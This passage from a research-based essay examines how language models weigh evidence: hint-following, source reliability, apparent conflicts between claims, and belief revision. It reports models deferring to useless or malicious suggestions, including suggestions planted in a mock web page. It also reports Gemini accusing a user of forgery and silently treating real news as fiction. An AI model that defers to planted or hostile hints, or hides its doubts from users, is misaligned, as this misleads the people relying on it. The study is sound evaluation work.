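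| Declared accuracy | Shift by the formula | Mean shift in Qwen | Mean shift in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | minus infinity | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 100% | plus infinity | +4.41 | +2.10 |

A predictor with 25% accuracy is useless, yet its suggestions raised the rate at which Qwen chose the suggested option from 49% to 85%, and Gemma's rate from 49% to 72%. If a predictor is never right, the option it suggests must be wrong, but both models still moved towards that option. As the declared accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the formula's shift grows by 5.89 units, whereas Qwen's grew by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40.

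The models responded mainly to the fact that someone had suggested an answer, and only slightly to how good the suggestion was. Credulity alone doesn't explain this, because at 95% Qwen's response was almost exactly right, and at 75% Gemma already trusted the predictor too little.

Perhaps the models didn't believe the description, or thought the user was hinting at the answer the user wanted. A reader may reasonably doubt that a predictor scores 0%. But that doubt would have to be extreme to justify a shift of 2.70 units in response to a useless source, and pleasing the user isn't a way of weighing evidence. The models could lower the odds of an answer when the wording was plain. When a professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

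In a further test, the suggestion came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The average shift was still positive, at about 0.44 in both models, but the shifts varied a lot and were negative on many questions. In their reasoning, the models sometimes treated the suggestion as an instruction and sometimes rejected it because of the stated intent.

The version closest to ordinary use put the suggestion inside a mock web page of questions and answers. Nearly all the suggestions in this test were wrong. The dog's suggestion influenced Gemma more there (3.18 units) than when the user mentioned it directly (1.91, on the same questions). Warning the model that the excerpt was untrusted and not to rely on the suggested answer reduced the influence by 1.0 to 2.0 units, depending on the model and the source, but left about 1.0 to 2.1 units.

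### How rewards could produce the pattern

Guo and colleagues offer an explanation based on training. Suppose a developer gives a model a reward R whenever it picks the suggested answer, and subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the answers it gave before this training. To maximize the reward minus the penalty, the model must add R/β to the log-odds that the earlier model would have given the suggested answer on the same prompt. This addition is the same for every question and source because the reward doesn't depend on whether the source knows anything.

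This compares a model before and after training, whereas the experiments compare one trained model with and without a suggestion. To connect the two, the researchers write the measured shift as A + B − C. A is how much the suggestion shifts the model's answers before training. B is how much training changes answers when a suggestion is present, and C is how much it changes them, as a side effect, when there is none. Suppose that before training an option's log-odds are 0 without a suggestion and 0.5 with one, and that after training they are 0.4 and 2.2. Then A is 0.5, B is 1.7 and C is 0.4, so the measured shift is 1.8, which equals the difference between 2.2 and 0.4.

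The makers of Qwen and Gemma haven't released the intermediate versions needed to measure these parts, so Guo and colleagues trained a very small model on 800 artificial questions. They first taught it to respond correctly to two sources, a weak one that carried no information and a strong one that was correct about 47.5% of the time, an accuracy worth 1 unit. Then they rewarded it equally for following either source. Afterwards, it moved substantially towards the weak source's suggestions and even further towards the strong one's, much as Qwen followed the professor more than the dog.

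So rewards for agreement *can* create trust in a source that a model had correctly ignored. The researchers say it is unknown whether they did so in Qwen and Gemma. They also chose which stage of their small model to analyse because its curves at that stage resembled those of the real models, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems. All three real models are very small by current standards, because taking hundreds of samples per question from a large one costs too much. Larger models may well use declared accuracy better.

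### The evidence behind a probability

Bayes' rule needs a prior and a reliability. Both are probabilities, and a probability doesn't reveal how much evidence produced it.

An observer tosses a coin of unknown bias and starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely. After seeing k heads in n tosses, the observer should expect heads on the next toss with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). This probability is 0.5 both after one head in two tosses and after twenty heads in forty. If the next toss is heads, it rises to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second.

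The same goes for a source's track record. An informant who has been right in 7 cases out of 10 looks about as good as one who has been right in 700 out of 1,000, with an estimated r of 0.67 against 0.70. Three more mistakes each would hardly change the second estimate, but they would lower the first to 0.53 and reduce the likelihood ratio of that informant's next report on a four-option question from 6 to about 3.4.

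Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish the *content* of a belief, what it predicts now, from its *weight*, the number of new observations it is worth. To measure weight, they gave a model some evidence about a coin, added sixteen new tosses, and compared how much the old evidence and the new tosses influenced its final prediction. If the old evidence has four times the influence of the sixteen tosses, the belief is worth 64 tosses. For an ideal observer, the weight is the number of tosses behind the belief.

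The experiment gave nine models whose weights are public, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the same 64 tosses either as a written-out sequence or as a count of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat the two alike. Depending on the model, the sequence was treated as worth 20 to 53 tosses and the count as worth 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Even when a model's estimates from the two formats agreed to within 0.02, sixteen new tosses usually moved one estimate much further than the other. Which one moved further depended on the model.

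The wording of the question mattered too. The 397-billion-parameter model gave a stated count of 64 tosses the weight of 9 when asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred, and the weight of 25 when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, even though the ideal answers to both questions come from the same belief.

In the test that involved testimony, the prompt gave a source's accuracy on earlier tasks (95% or 55%) and the probability of heads it now reported. A reader who allows for the source's reliability should discount the report from the start and drop it once enough tosses contradict it. Of the six models in this test, only Qwen3-32B did both. Llama-3.1-8B kept the reported figure after sixteen contrary tosses, as though it were a rule, but revised it when asked about the next toss.

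Li and colleagues think that these models estimate the amount of evidence afresh from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count. Their best support comes from tests in which the models reasoned before answering. Three of the models wrote down the old count, added the new tosses and answered from the total, and 64 tosses had the weight of 58 to 67 whether they were given as a count or as a sequence. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the count only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the sequence.

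If they are right, it would be useful to know how much weight a model gives to an answer that has no text behind it, such as a fact from training. Li and colleagues didn't test stored knowledge, but they did write predictions directly into the internal activations of three models. In the two smallest, sixteen tosses erased most of the written prediction, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the written prediction held up about as well as an ordinary one. We can't infer from either result how many documents it should take to move GPT-4o from 1975.

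### Reports of unequal quality

Kim and colleagues, who found that irrelevant passages lowered models' confidence, also varied the quality of relevant ones. Under Bayes' rule, good evidence for an answer should raise confidence in it, and stronger evidence should raise it more. Correct passages did raise confidence, with GPT-4o's rising from 0.93 to 0.99 on science questions. Passages with false statements in place of the true ones lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence to 0.88 but had no reliable effect on GPT-3.5's, even though its accuracy dropped from 67% to 57%. When the researchers kept the correct passage and added half as many sentences contradicting it, both models were about as confident as with the correct passage alone.

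They also wrote pairs of passages that contained the same right answer, one from a reputable authority and the other from an anonymous post. Both models rightly stated higher confidence after the authority's passage, but their answers were somewhat more accurate after the anonymous post. The models' answers could change with the passage, so Guo and colleagues' method, which follows one fixed option, is a cleaner test of Bayes' rule.

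An experiment with software memory suggests what happens when a source's reliability is ignored. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) built a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer. When someone mentions a value, the program updates these probabilities with the rule derived above, which assumes that the speaker states the true value with probability r and that the remaining probability is split equally among the false values.

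With the same r for every statement, the Bayesian version did no better than keeping the latest value. On 385 questions about long conversations, an automatic judge accepted 69.6% of the Bayesian version's answers and 72.5% of the answers from the version that kept the latest value. In a simulation with contradictory statements, the Bayesian version scored 67.1 and the other scored 73.5. But when r varied with each source's actual trustworthiness, the scores were 100 and 74.3. If every statement has the same likelihood ratio, a value gains support from being repeated or recent, no matter who stated it.

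A real program has to estimate r, and Singh had a language model do this from the speaker's phrasing, with low values for "maybe" and "I think" and high ones for "confirmed". On invented scenarios where confident speakers were usually right, the memory scored 100, against 67 for keeping the latest value and 90 for a language model that read all the statements. Where the false statement was confident and the true one hesitant, it scored 0. Because most of the scenarios were built so that confident speakers were right, the perfect scores are weak evidence about real conversations. They do show that the benefit came from the differences in r. Qwen and Gemma, which hardly distinguished a useless predictor from a good one, would lose most of that benefit.

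### Can a model report its prior?

A model may not have a definite prior for Bayes' rule to start from, or may not be able to report one. Kim and colleagues measured confidence in three ways (stated numbers, token probabilities and repeated sampling), and the results sometimes differed on whether better evidence had any effect. The gap between measures was extreme in the smaller models Li and colleagues tested. After 64 coin tosses, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to heads as the next word followed the proportion of heads fairly closely, but its stated estimate of heads in the next hundred tosses hardly followed it at all. When a source told the model the rate of heads instead, the stated estimate followed that rate more closely than the next-word probability did.

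This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ask a small model for its prior and then apply the formula. With a likelihood ratio of 7, a prior of 0.10 gives a posterior of 0.44 and a prior of 0.30 gives 0.75, so an error of that size in the prior can change which answer is most probable.

But it barely weakens the main finding about hints. Guo and colleagues took the priors from repeated answers, not from the models' statements about themselves, and the formula gives the same shift for every prior. A useless predictor should add nothing to the log-odds, whether they start at −2 or +1. Counting also introduces error, but for an option that a model picks half the time, the standard error of the log-odds from 200 answers is only about 0.14, and averaging over 200 questions reduces it further. That is small compared with the shifts to be explained, which were 1.59 and 2.70.

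The doubt also applies less to the strongest models, whose stated probabilities predicted their other answers well in Smolin and Wilder's tests. A stated prior from such a model is a reasonable starting point, but with a small model it is safer to ask the question many times and count how often each answer appears.

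## Two people called Michael Jordan: conflicts that are only apparent

A model recalls that Michael Jordan was born in 1963, and a page in its input gives 1956. Both years are right, because the basketball player was born in 1963 and Michael I. Jordan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was born in 1956. If the model applies Bayes' rule before checking which Jordan the page describes, it will mistakenly count the page as evidence against its memory.

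The first step is to check whether the two claims can both be true. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, treat answers as compatible if one person could reasonably accept all of them. This test is harder to apply than it sounds because ordinary sentences leave a lot out. "Jordan was born in 1956" doesn't specify which Jordan, and other sentences omit the place, the date or the unit of measurement. A reader has to fill in these details before comparing the claims.

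### What the sentences leave out

A shared name is the simplest cause. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, give the example of a search for "When is ACL 2024?", which finds both the Austin City Limits music festival in October and a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August. The model's memory can be as ambiguous as the page. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) explains how to build a database from facts that a language model recalls. Each request includes a description of the thing in question, because facts recalled about "Munich" could concern the city or a 2005 film. The model likewise answered 1963 to a question that didn't specify which Jordan.

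The same description can refer to different things for different people. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, ask which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorized first. The answer is AstraZeneca's in South Korea and Pfizer's in Australia. A description can also refer to nobody. Suppose one page says Google's chief executive in 1995 was in California and another says he was in New York. Google was founded in 1998, so there was no such person. Bertrand Russell would have called both statements false, and P. F. Strawson would have called them neither true nor false. On either view, it makes no sense to choose between them.

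Superlatives often differ by definition. King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia is the world's largest by area, while Atlanta's is the busiest by passengers. Cattan and colleagues also found search results that dated Toyota's beginnings to 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these were the years of different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a first car. Differences in units can also look like contradictions. A car that gets 30 miles to the gallon in an American review gets 36 in a British one, because the British gallon is about 20% larger.

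Figures can also hold of different dates. The International Space Station had received 244 people by September 2021, 258 by May 2022 and 279 by March 2024. These figures are all compatible because each comes with its date. (An undated figure is harder, since the world may have changed since the model's training.)

Sometimes two claims differ only in their level of detail. "April 1912" and "10 April 1912" agree about when the Titanic sailed. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses medical cases in which one diagnosis names a syndrome and the other names the germ that caused it. Clinicians had marked both diagnoses as correct.

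### Adding "both are true" to the comparison

Suppose that before opening the page, the model gives a probability of 0.01 to being wrong about the player's birth year, 0.05 to the page being wrong, and 0.10 to the page being about another Michael Jordan, and that at most one of these is true. There is then a 0.84 probability that none is true, but in that case the two years would match, so the mismatch rules it out. If the other three possibilities predict the mismatch equally well, the new probability of each is its prior divided by 0.16, the sum of the three priors.

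| Hypothesis | Prior | After the mismatch | Page also mentions six NBA titles | Page also mentions a Berkeley professorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | 0.01 | 6% | 16% | 0.1% |
| The page is wrong | 0.05 | 31% | 82% | 0.5% |
| Different people | 0.10 | 63% | 2% | 99.4% |

The last two columns assume that each detail is 100 times as probable on a page about the man it fits.

A model that leaves out the possibility of a second Jordan has only the first two hypotheses, so it would give the page an 83% chance of being wrong (0.05/0.06). With the third hypothesis included, the page has about a 69% chance of being right (6% plus 63%), and the model's memory has a 94% chance. The biggest error comes from leaving out a hypothesis, and judging the page's reliability more carefully would not correct it.

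Often, some of the three hypotheses predict the mismatch better than others. If the model has also learned that the computer scientist was born in 1956, a page about him should give that year, whereas a mistake could produce any of, say, twenty years. Allowing for this raises the probability of "different people" from 63% to 97%.

The priors should depend on the name and the subject. Cattan and colleagues had experts examine the search results for 458 queries and found some disagreement in 297. In 115 of those, the answers were compatible, and misinformation was the cause in only 5. This suggests the prior for compatibility should usually be well above zero. But the researchers chose queries that were likely to produce disagreement, and they compared pages with one another, not with a model's memory, so these counts can't be used directly as priors.

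### The principle of charity

The philosopher Neil Wilson introduced the principle of charity in 1959 with an example. A man called Charles makes five statements about "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a certain Latin construction, and was married to Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to take the name as referring to whoever fits the most statements. That is Julius Caesar, even though he never married Boadicea.

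W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson later applied the idea to whole languages. Davidson argued that we can identify what people's beliefs are about only if we take most of those beliefs to be true. An interpreter who thought almost all of someone's remarks about "Caesar" were false would have no good reason to think the remarks were about Caesar.

Wilson's rule works well for the page about Jordan. It picks the person who makes the most statements true and accepts that some will turn out false. If the page mentions a chair at Berkeley and work on machine learning, more of its statements are true of the computer scientist, and the birth year of 1956 is correct. If the page mentions six championships with Chicago, more are true of the player, and the year is an error.

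Readers take charity too far when they insist on interpreting every statement as true. They can always explain away a contradiction by supposing a namesake, an unusual definition or a missing date, but if they always do so, they will never find a mistake. One query used by Cattan and colleagues asks when season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* came out. The season premiered on 4 April 2017 and ended on 30 May, but one website gives 30 May as its release date. A model answered that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May. This answer makes both dates seem right, but it repeats the website's error to someone who asked a simple question. Cattan and colleagues rightly marked it as a failure.

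A model can guard against this by giving "both are true" a prior, like any other hypothesis, and letting the rest of the page count for or against it. There are two famous men called Michael Jordan. But reconciling 1965 and 1976 as the year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of the House Administration Committee would require a second Frank Thompson Jr. who chaired the same committee, or two separate terms by the same man. Either should have a tiny prior, so an error remains by far the better explanation.

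### Early tests

Zhang and Choi had annotators look for questions whose answers depend on when or where somebody asks them. About 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used collection, were of this kind. Zhang and Choi also tested question-answering systems on questions that stated the time or place, for instance by ending with "as of 2017". Even systems that searched an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia were about 15 percentage points less accurate when the answer had changed since their training data was collected. Accuracy was also 10 points lower for rarely mentioned places than for often mentioned ones. A system that assumes a question is about the usual country will treat any page about a different country as a contradiction.

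Lee and colleagues tested how language models handle shared names. They took groups of people, places and things with the same name from Wikipedia, used language models to write 36,098 questions that identified their subject only by that name, and supplied a document about each member of the group. A complete response had to give every correct answer and identify whom or what each was about. The worst failure was to merge facts about different members into one answer. When asked about Senator Grundy's time in the US Senate, Llama 2 7B combined the terms of two senators, Joseph and Felix Grundy, and replied that he served from 1929 to 1930 and again from 1829 to 1838.

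GPT-4 answered 39% of its 500 questions completely and gave merged answers to 21%. Most of its other answers left somebody out or didn't specify whom they were about. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised complete answers to 59% and lowered merged ones to 13%. When given one document at a time, all the models usually found the answer, so their main difficulty was keeping the people apart.

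*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) studied real contradictions, where "both are true" is the wrong conclusion. The researchers checked 261 tags that Wikipedia's editors had used to mark passages as inconsistent, and could confirm only 130. Perhaps human readers also report contradictions too easily, although a tag can be invalid for other reasons. The researchers used the confirmed contradictions to write 253 questions, each with two passages that give different answers, such as whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. A response was correct if it gave both answers and acknowledged that they conflict, and wrong if it treated both as possible without mentioning the contradiction.

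Of the 48 questions that people graded by hand, GPT-4 answered only 6.3% correctly. It usually reported just one of the figures. When the researchers asked directly whether the passages conflicted, it found about 90% of the conflicts. But when they edited the passages to agree, GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the pairs as free of conflict, and it often made up a reason why the others conflicted. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, a "yes" from GPT-4 should multiply the odds of a real conflict by only 1.6 to 2.1, depending on how one counts its partly correct answers.

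### Naming the cause

Each of those tests covered one kind of case, but a model reading search results isn't told which kind it is dealing with. Cattan and colleagues therefore had models sort their 458 queries into five types: no conflict, compatible answers, conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 65.3% correct. The differences between the types are subtle, and the human experts had to discuss their disagreements, so it isn't reasonable to expect a score near 100%.

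Each type of conflict needs a different response. When the researchers told models the correct type, the share of suitable responses rose by about 24 percentage points on average. Queries with compatible answers were among the easier cases. Without any help, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode responded suitably to 83% of them, compared with 36% of queries with conflicting opinions. When models failed on queries with compatible answers, they most often gave only one of the correct answers.

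Newer models have improved somewhat. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the sorting task on 406 of the queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 70.0% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash 61.3%. Giving the newer model more time to reason lowered its score to 66.7%. Telling a model the correct type of conflict still improved its final answers, but by only 6 to 7 points. Telling it a type that a model had predicted also improved the answers, but that gain disappeared when a different model graded them.

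The same experiments include a clear case of too much charity. Khatri and colleagues also tested models that return probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. They asked one of these, Jev 1.13, a series of yes/no questions, including whether all the answers to a query could be correct. In a preliminary sample, Jev gave this an average probability of 0.81 when the answers were compatible and 0.69 when they were opposing opinions. When this question was considered first, Jev classed 89 of 102 contested queries, such as whether fasting helps diabetics, as compatible. Asking first whether the topic was contested raised its overall accuracy from 47% to 64%, about the same as with a single five-option question.

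Real errors can also go unnoticed. Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries whose sources agreed and rewrote one source to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified misinformation in 52% of these cases and reported no conflict in 28%. When the sources were unaltered, it reported misinformation in only 3%.

Yang and colleagues tested newer models on shared names, using 1,000 items from *AmbigDocs*. They measured each document's contribution to an answer by how much including it raised the answer's probability under a small language model. In Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the first document contributed 69% on average. On a scale from 0 (equal use of all documents) to 100 (complete reliance on one), GPT-5 scored 26, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 24 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.

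These scores only measure whether a model ignored somebody, so the merged answer about Senator Grundy, which uses both documents, might score very well even though it fails to keep two people apart. A count of merged answers from current models, like the one in the older test, would be useful.

### Separating the readings, or asking

Once a model identifies a possible second Jordan, it can use the page's description to check its memory again for when Michael I. Jordan, the computer scientist, was born. If it recalls 1956, the conflict is resolved and the page has some support. If it recalls a different year, the page and its memory conflict about the same man, and the model has to weigh one against the other.

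The answer should separate the readings. Someone who asks when Michael Jordan was born almost certainly means the player, so a good answer gives 1963 and adds that the page is about a computer scientist born in 1956. For "When is ACL 2024?", neither reading is clearly more likely, so the answer should give both events with their dates. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) classes a question as ambiguous if it gives only a shared name and could plausibly be about several things. The question about Jordan is ambiguous by that standard, but Lee and colleagues point out that a direct answer can still be useful when one reading is much more likely.

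Asking the user what they meant is better when there are too many readings to list, or when a wrong guess would be expensive, for example if the user wants a flight booked to ACL. But asking takes the user's time, and it is impossible when a program sent the question and nobody is there to reply. Cattan and colleagues chose combined answers over clarifying questions because they wanted one approach for every kind of conflict. Neither approach helps when a user asks who Google's chief executive was in 1995. The model should explain that the company didn't exist yet.

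## A model that disputes the year: old errors and new events

In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model and couldn't persuade it that the year was 2025. His account appears in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. He gave Gemini articles and images from that year, and it replied that they were all fake and that he was using generative AI to trick it. As evidence, it listed "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries and pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails of a Google image search. Karpathy then realized he had left the search tool off. With the tool on, Gemini looked up the news and admitted he must have been right.

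Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reported the exchange a few days later, and Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data ended in 2024. Karpathy suspected that he had an early version with a stale system prompt, the text a developer puts before every conversation. A stale prompt can't be the whole explanation. Alice Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue of her newsletter about recent events in AI, and her system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, the model placed that date in the future and classed the newsletter as fiction, partly because it didn't think GPT-5 was real. It then returned the edits without mentioning any of this.

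Gemini 2.5, the previous version, had the same problem. In an April 2025 forum post, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user quotes output that attributes dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* (2025), the model's output includes a question about whether a document that cites sources from March 2025 is a scenario written from a future perspective.

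### Fiction, a test or a forgery

Gemini was wrong about the year, but a reader without a clock or a search engine has some reason to doubt a page that seems to come from the future. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, complain that theories of belief change often don't specify exactly what the reasoner has observed. They imagine a scientist who thinks heavy objects fall faster, drops a textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. She has observed one result, and she probably won't accept a general law from it. Gemini had likewise observed only that its input contained articles dated 2025. The articles might have been genuine, fictional, written for a test, or forged.

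If all of a model's training text dates from 2024 or earlier, fiction is a natural guess for a document about late 2025, because everything in that text about the period was a forecast, a plan or a story. The rule "texts about 2025 are speculative" had no exceptions in training, but it fails once people use the model in 2025. This may be part of why the model disputes the year. Blair suspects another cause, that Google trained Gemini too heavily on evaluations and so made it too likely to assume it is in one.

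Developers test models constantly, so a model that suspects it is being tested is often right. But testers live in the present and can use real news, so being tested gives the model no reason to doubt the date unless it also assumes that the testers made the date up.

Forgery is the most reasonable thing to suspect when the evidence is a single picture. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, found that many viral images of the arrest were AI-generated. A model that doubted one of those images would often have been right, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the capture hadn't happened. Karpathy supplied all of his material himself. If he was playing a trick, that would explain ten articles about as well as one, so the tenth added little. Gemini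 was right to give more weight to search results, because the user doesn't control how they reach the model.

The "dead giveaways" are much weaker evidence. If a model finds signs of forgery as easily in genuine pages as in forged ones, the signs have a likelihood ratio near 1 and are almost no evidence of forgery. Chatbots also make the opposite mistake of accepting fakes as genuine. When the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) asked about fake content, including AI-generated images, several models gave them misinformation.

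Some suspicion of Karpathy was fine, but the worst mistake was Gemini's prior, which gave almost no probability to the year being 2025. A model can work out before reading anything that the year is probably later than its training data, because companies take months to prepare a model for release and people then use it for months or years. Suppose Karpathy's articles were 100 times as probable if the year was 2025 as if it was still 2024. By Bayes' rule, a model that started at 0.9 for 2025 should end above 0.99, while one that started at 0.0001 should end at only about 0.01.

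### The book, the magazine and the robot

When a page contradicts a stored belief, the belief may have been wrong all along, or it may have been right until the world changed. Correcting an old error is *belief revision*, and adjusting a belief to a change in the world is *belief update*. *Belief revision and rational inference* (Freund and Lehmann, 1994) lists the assumptions behind the standard theory of revision, including that the reasoner's knowledge changes but the world does not. The theory gives new information precedence over old beliefs, but never because the old beliefs have gone out of date.

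The computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued that update needs its own rules in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (2009), a chapter that dates from the early 1990s. In their best-known example, a room contains a book and a magazine, and you know that exactly one of them is on the floor, but not which. If somebody looks in and tells you that the book is on the floor, you can infer that the magazine isn't. But if a robot puts the book on the floor, you can't infer anything about the magazine, because it may have been there already.

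Possible worlds let us state the difference exactly. A possible world here is one complete arrangement of the room. The reasoner gives each arrangement a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1.

| World | Before | After learning that the book is on the floor | After the robot puts the book on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the book is on the floor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the magazine is on the floor | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
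| Both are on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The third column comes from *conditioning*, the operation behind Bayes' rule. It removes the worlds that contradict the new information and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion. The fourth column comes from *imaging*, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1976. Imaging moves the probability of each world to the most similar world in which the new information is true. For the world with only the magazine on the floor, that is the world with both on the floor, so its 0.5 goes there. Conditioning can't produce this result because it can't raise a world's probability from 0.

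Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update uses no numbers. Rens (2015) explains in *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination* that, for each world the reasoner considers possible, it keeps the worlds which that world could most plausibly have turned into. Revision ranks all the worlds together and keeps only the best overall. Both imaging and this version of update need a judgement about which changes are small or plausible, and logic doesn't supply it.

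The choice between revision and update also affects related beliefs. Suppose a model believes that Lind is a city's mayor, but a page names Okafor. If Lind has left office, the model should still believe that Lind was mayor in the last year of its training data and signed that year's budget. If the model was wrong about Lind, it should doubt those beliefs too. Some beliefs cannot become outdated. No event after training could change the year Frank Thompson Jr. became a committee chairman, so if the model has stored 1975 and a page gives 1976, the model should always either revise its belief or reject the page's date.

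### How stored beliefs should age

A careful reasoner doesn't wait for a page before lowering its confidence in things that change. Suppose an office changes hands with probability 0.2 a year, and a model was 0.99 sure of the holder when its training data ended. If nobody returns to the office after leaving, the probability that the same person holds it *t* years later is

0.99 × 0.8^t,

which is about 0.63 after two years. Other beliefs age faster or slower.

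| Chance of change per year | At the end of training | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a birth year) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

If the old belief about who holds an office has a probability of 0.99, a report that somebody else now holds it needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to bring that probability down to one half. If the probability has fallen to 0.63 as the belief aged, a ratio of about 1.7 is enough. The professor's suggested exam answer had a likelihood ratio of 7. A report with that ratio would give a new office-holder a probability of only 0.07 in the first case, but 0.80 in the second.

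The rate of change can vary over time. A mayor with a fixed term is likely to stay in office until the next election, but much less likely to remain there afterwards. A model trained on text from 2024 had ample evidence that Donald Trump was running for president that year, so it should have treated a page from 2026 that calls him president as plausible. Yet *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) reproduces reasoning in which Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote that a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice-president "screams alternate reality or satire".

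Some of the other news in those searches was much harder to foresee, such as the Department of War and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. A low prior for each is fair, but two years without any improbable event would be even stranger. And because a novelist or forger could have invented thousands of other events, a report of this particular one has a higher likelihood ratio, as with the newspaper's lottery number.

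Documents also go out of date. Suppose a page from 2021 names one mayor and a model with training data up to 2024 gives another. Both may have been right at the time, if the office changed hands in between. In that case the model's answer is the better guess for today, even though the page is in its context. An undated page is much harder to use, because the reader can't tell whether the page or the model's information is older. Zhang and Choi's tests with an up-to-date Wikipedia showed that even access to a current document doesn't always help.

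### Whole histories instead of snapshots

Conditioning and imaging give different results in the robot example only because each world is a snapshot of the room. If each world is instead a complete history, which *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* calls a run, half of the probability goes to histories that begin with the book on the floor and half to histories that begin with the magazine there. In some histories of each kind, the robot comes in and puts the book on the floor.

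Ordinary conditioning gives both answers. If the robot is equally likely to act in either case, learning that it has acted leaves each starting state with a probability of 0.5, so the magazine is on the floor in half of the remaining histories. If nothing moves and somebody reports that the book is on the floor, only the histories that began with the book there remain. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, show in general that revision and update are both conditioning, applied to two different families of priors over histories.

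This is a strong objection to treating update as a separate kind of reasoning, and histories also handle cases that imaging gets wrong. Suppose you know that the robot moves a book only if it finds it on the table. If it moved the book, you can infer that the magazine was on the floor, so both are on the floor now. Imaging would still give this a probability of 0.5, because it uses only the result of the action and not what the action reveals about the past.

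This requires a much larger prior. Friedman and Halpern point out that even with only two possible states, there are uncountably many histories. The usual way to keep the prior manageable is to make the Markov assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state. The constant rate of 0.2 a year was an assumption of this kind.

Under it, the calculation has two steps, and Rens writes them in one formula. With his separate events combined into a single probability of change, it is

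new belief in w′ ∝ O(α, w′) × Σ_w T(w, w′) × b(w).

Here b(w) is the old probability of world w, T(w, w′) is the probability that w has since turned into w′, and O(α, w′) is the probability of receiving report α in w′. The sum adjusts the old beliefs for changes since they were formed, and the factor in front accounts for the report. In the office example, the sum lowers the probability that the old holder is still in office from 0.99 to 0.63, and a report with a likelihood ratio of 7 then raises the new holder's probability to 0.80.

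An example that Rens takes from Craig Boutilier shows why a reasoner needs both revision and update. You believe that a beaker contains acid, but when you dip litmus paper into it, the paper turns blue, which indicates a base. A sensible person would conclude that the beaker never held acid. Pure update instead assumes that your old belief was true, so you would have to conclude that something odd had happened, such as someone switching the contents. Boutilier's remedy is to predict how the world may have changed and then revise in light of the observation. Rens prefers to do revision and update separately and mix the results, weighted by how far the new information signals a change in the world.

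Both explanations are possible in the office example too. After two years, the probability that somebody else holds the office is about 0.366, made up of a 0.01 chance that the model was wrong from the start and a 0.356 chance that the office has since changed hands. If the model becomes convinced that somebody else holds the office, it should therefore be about 97% sure that its old belief was once true. For a birth year, all the doubt would be about an original error.

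The distinction between revision and update still holds despite the objection, but it now separates histories in which the model was wrong from histories in which the world changed. Gemini treats 2025 as if its prior gave almost no probability to histories in which time has passed since its training.

### Denials of real news

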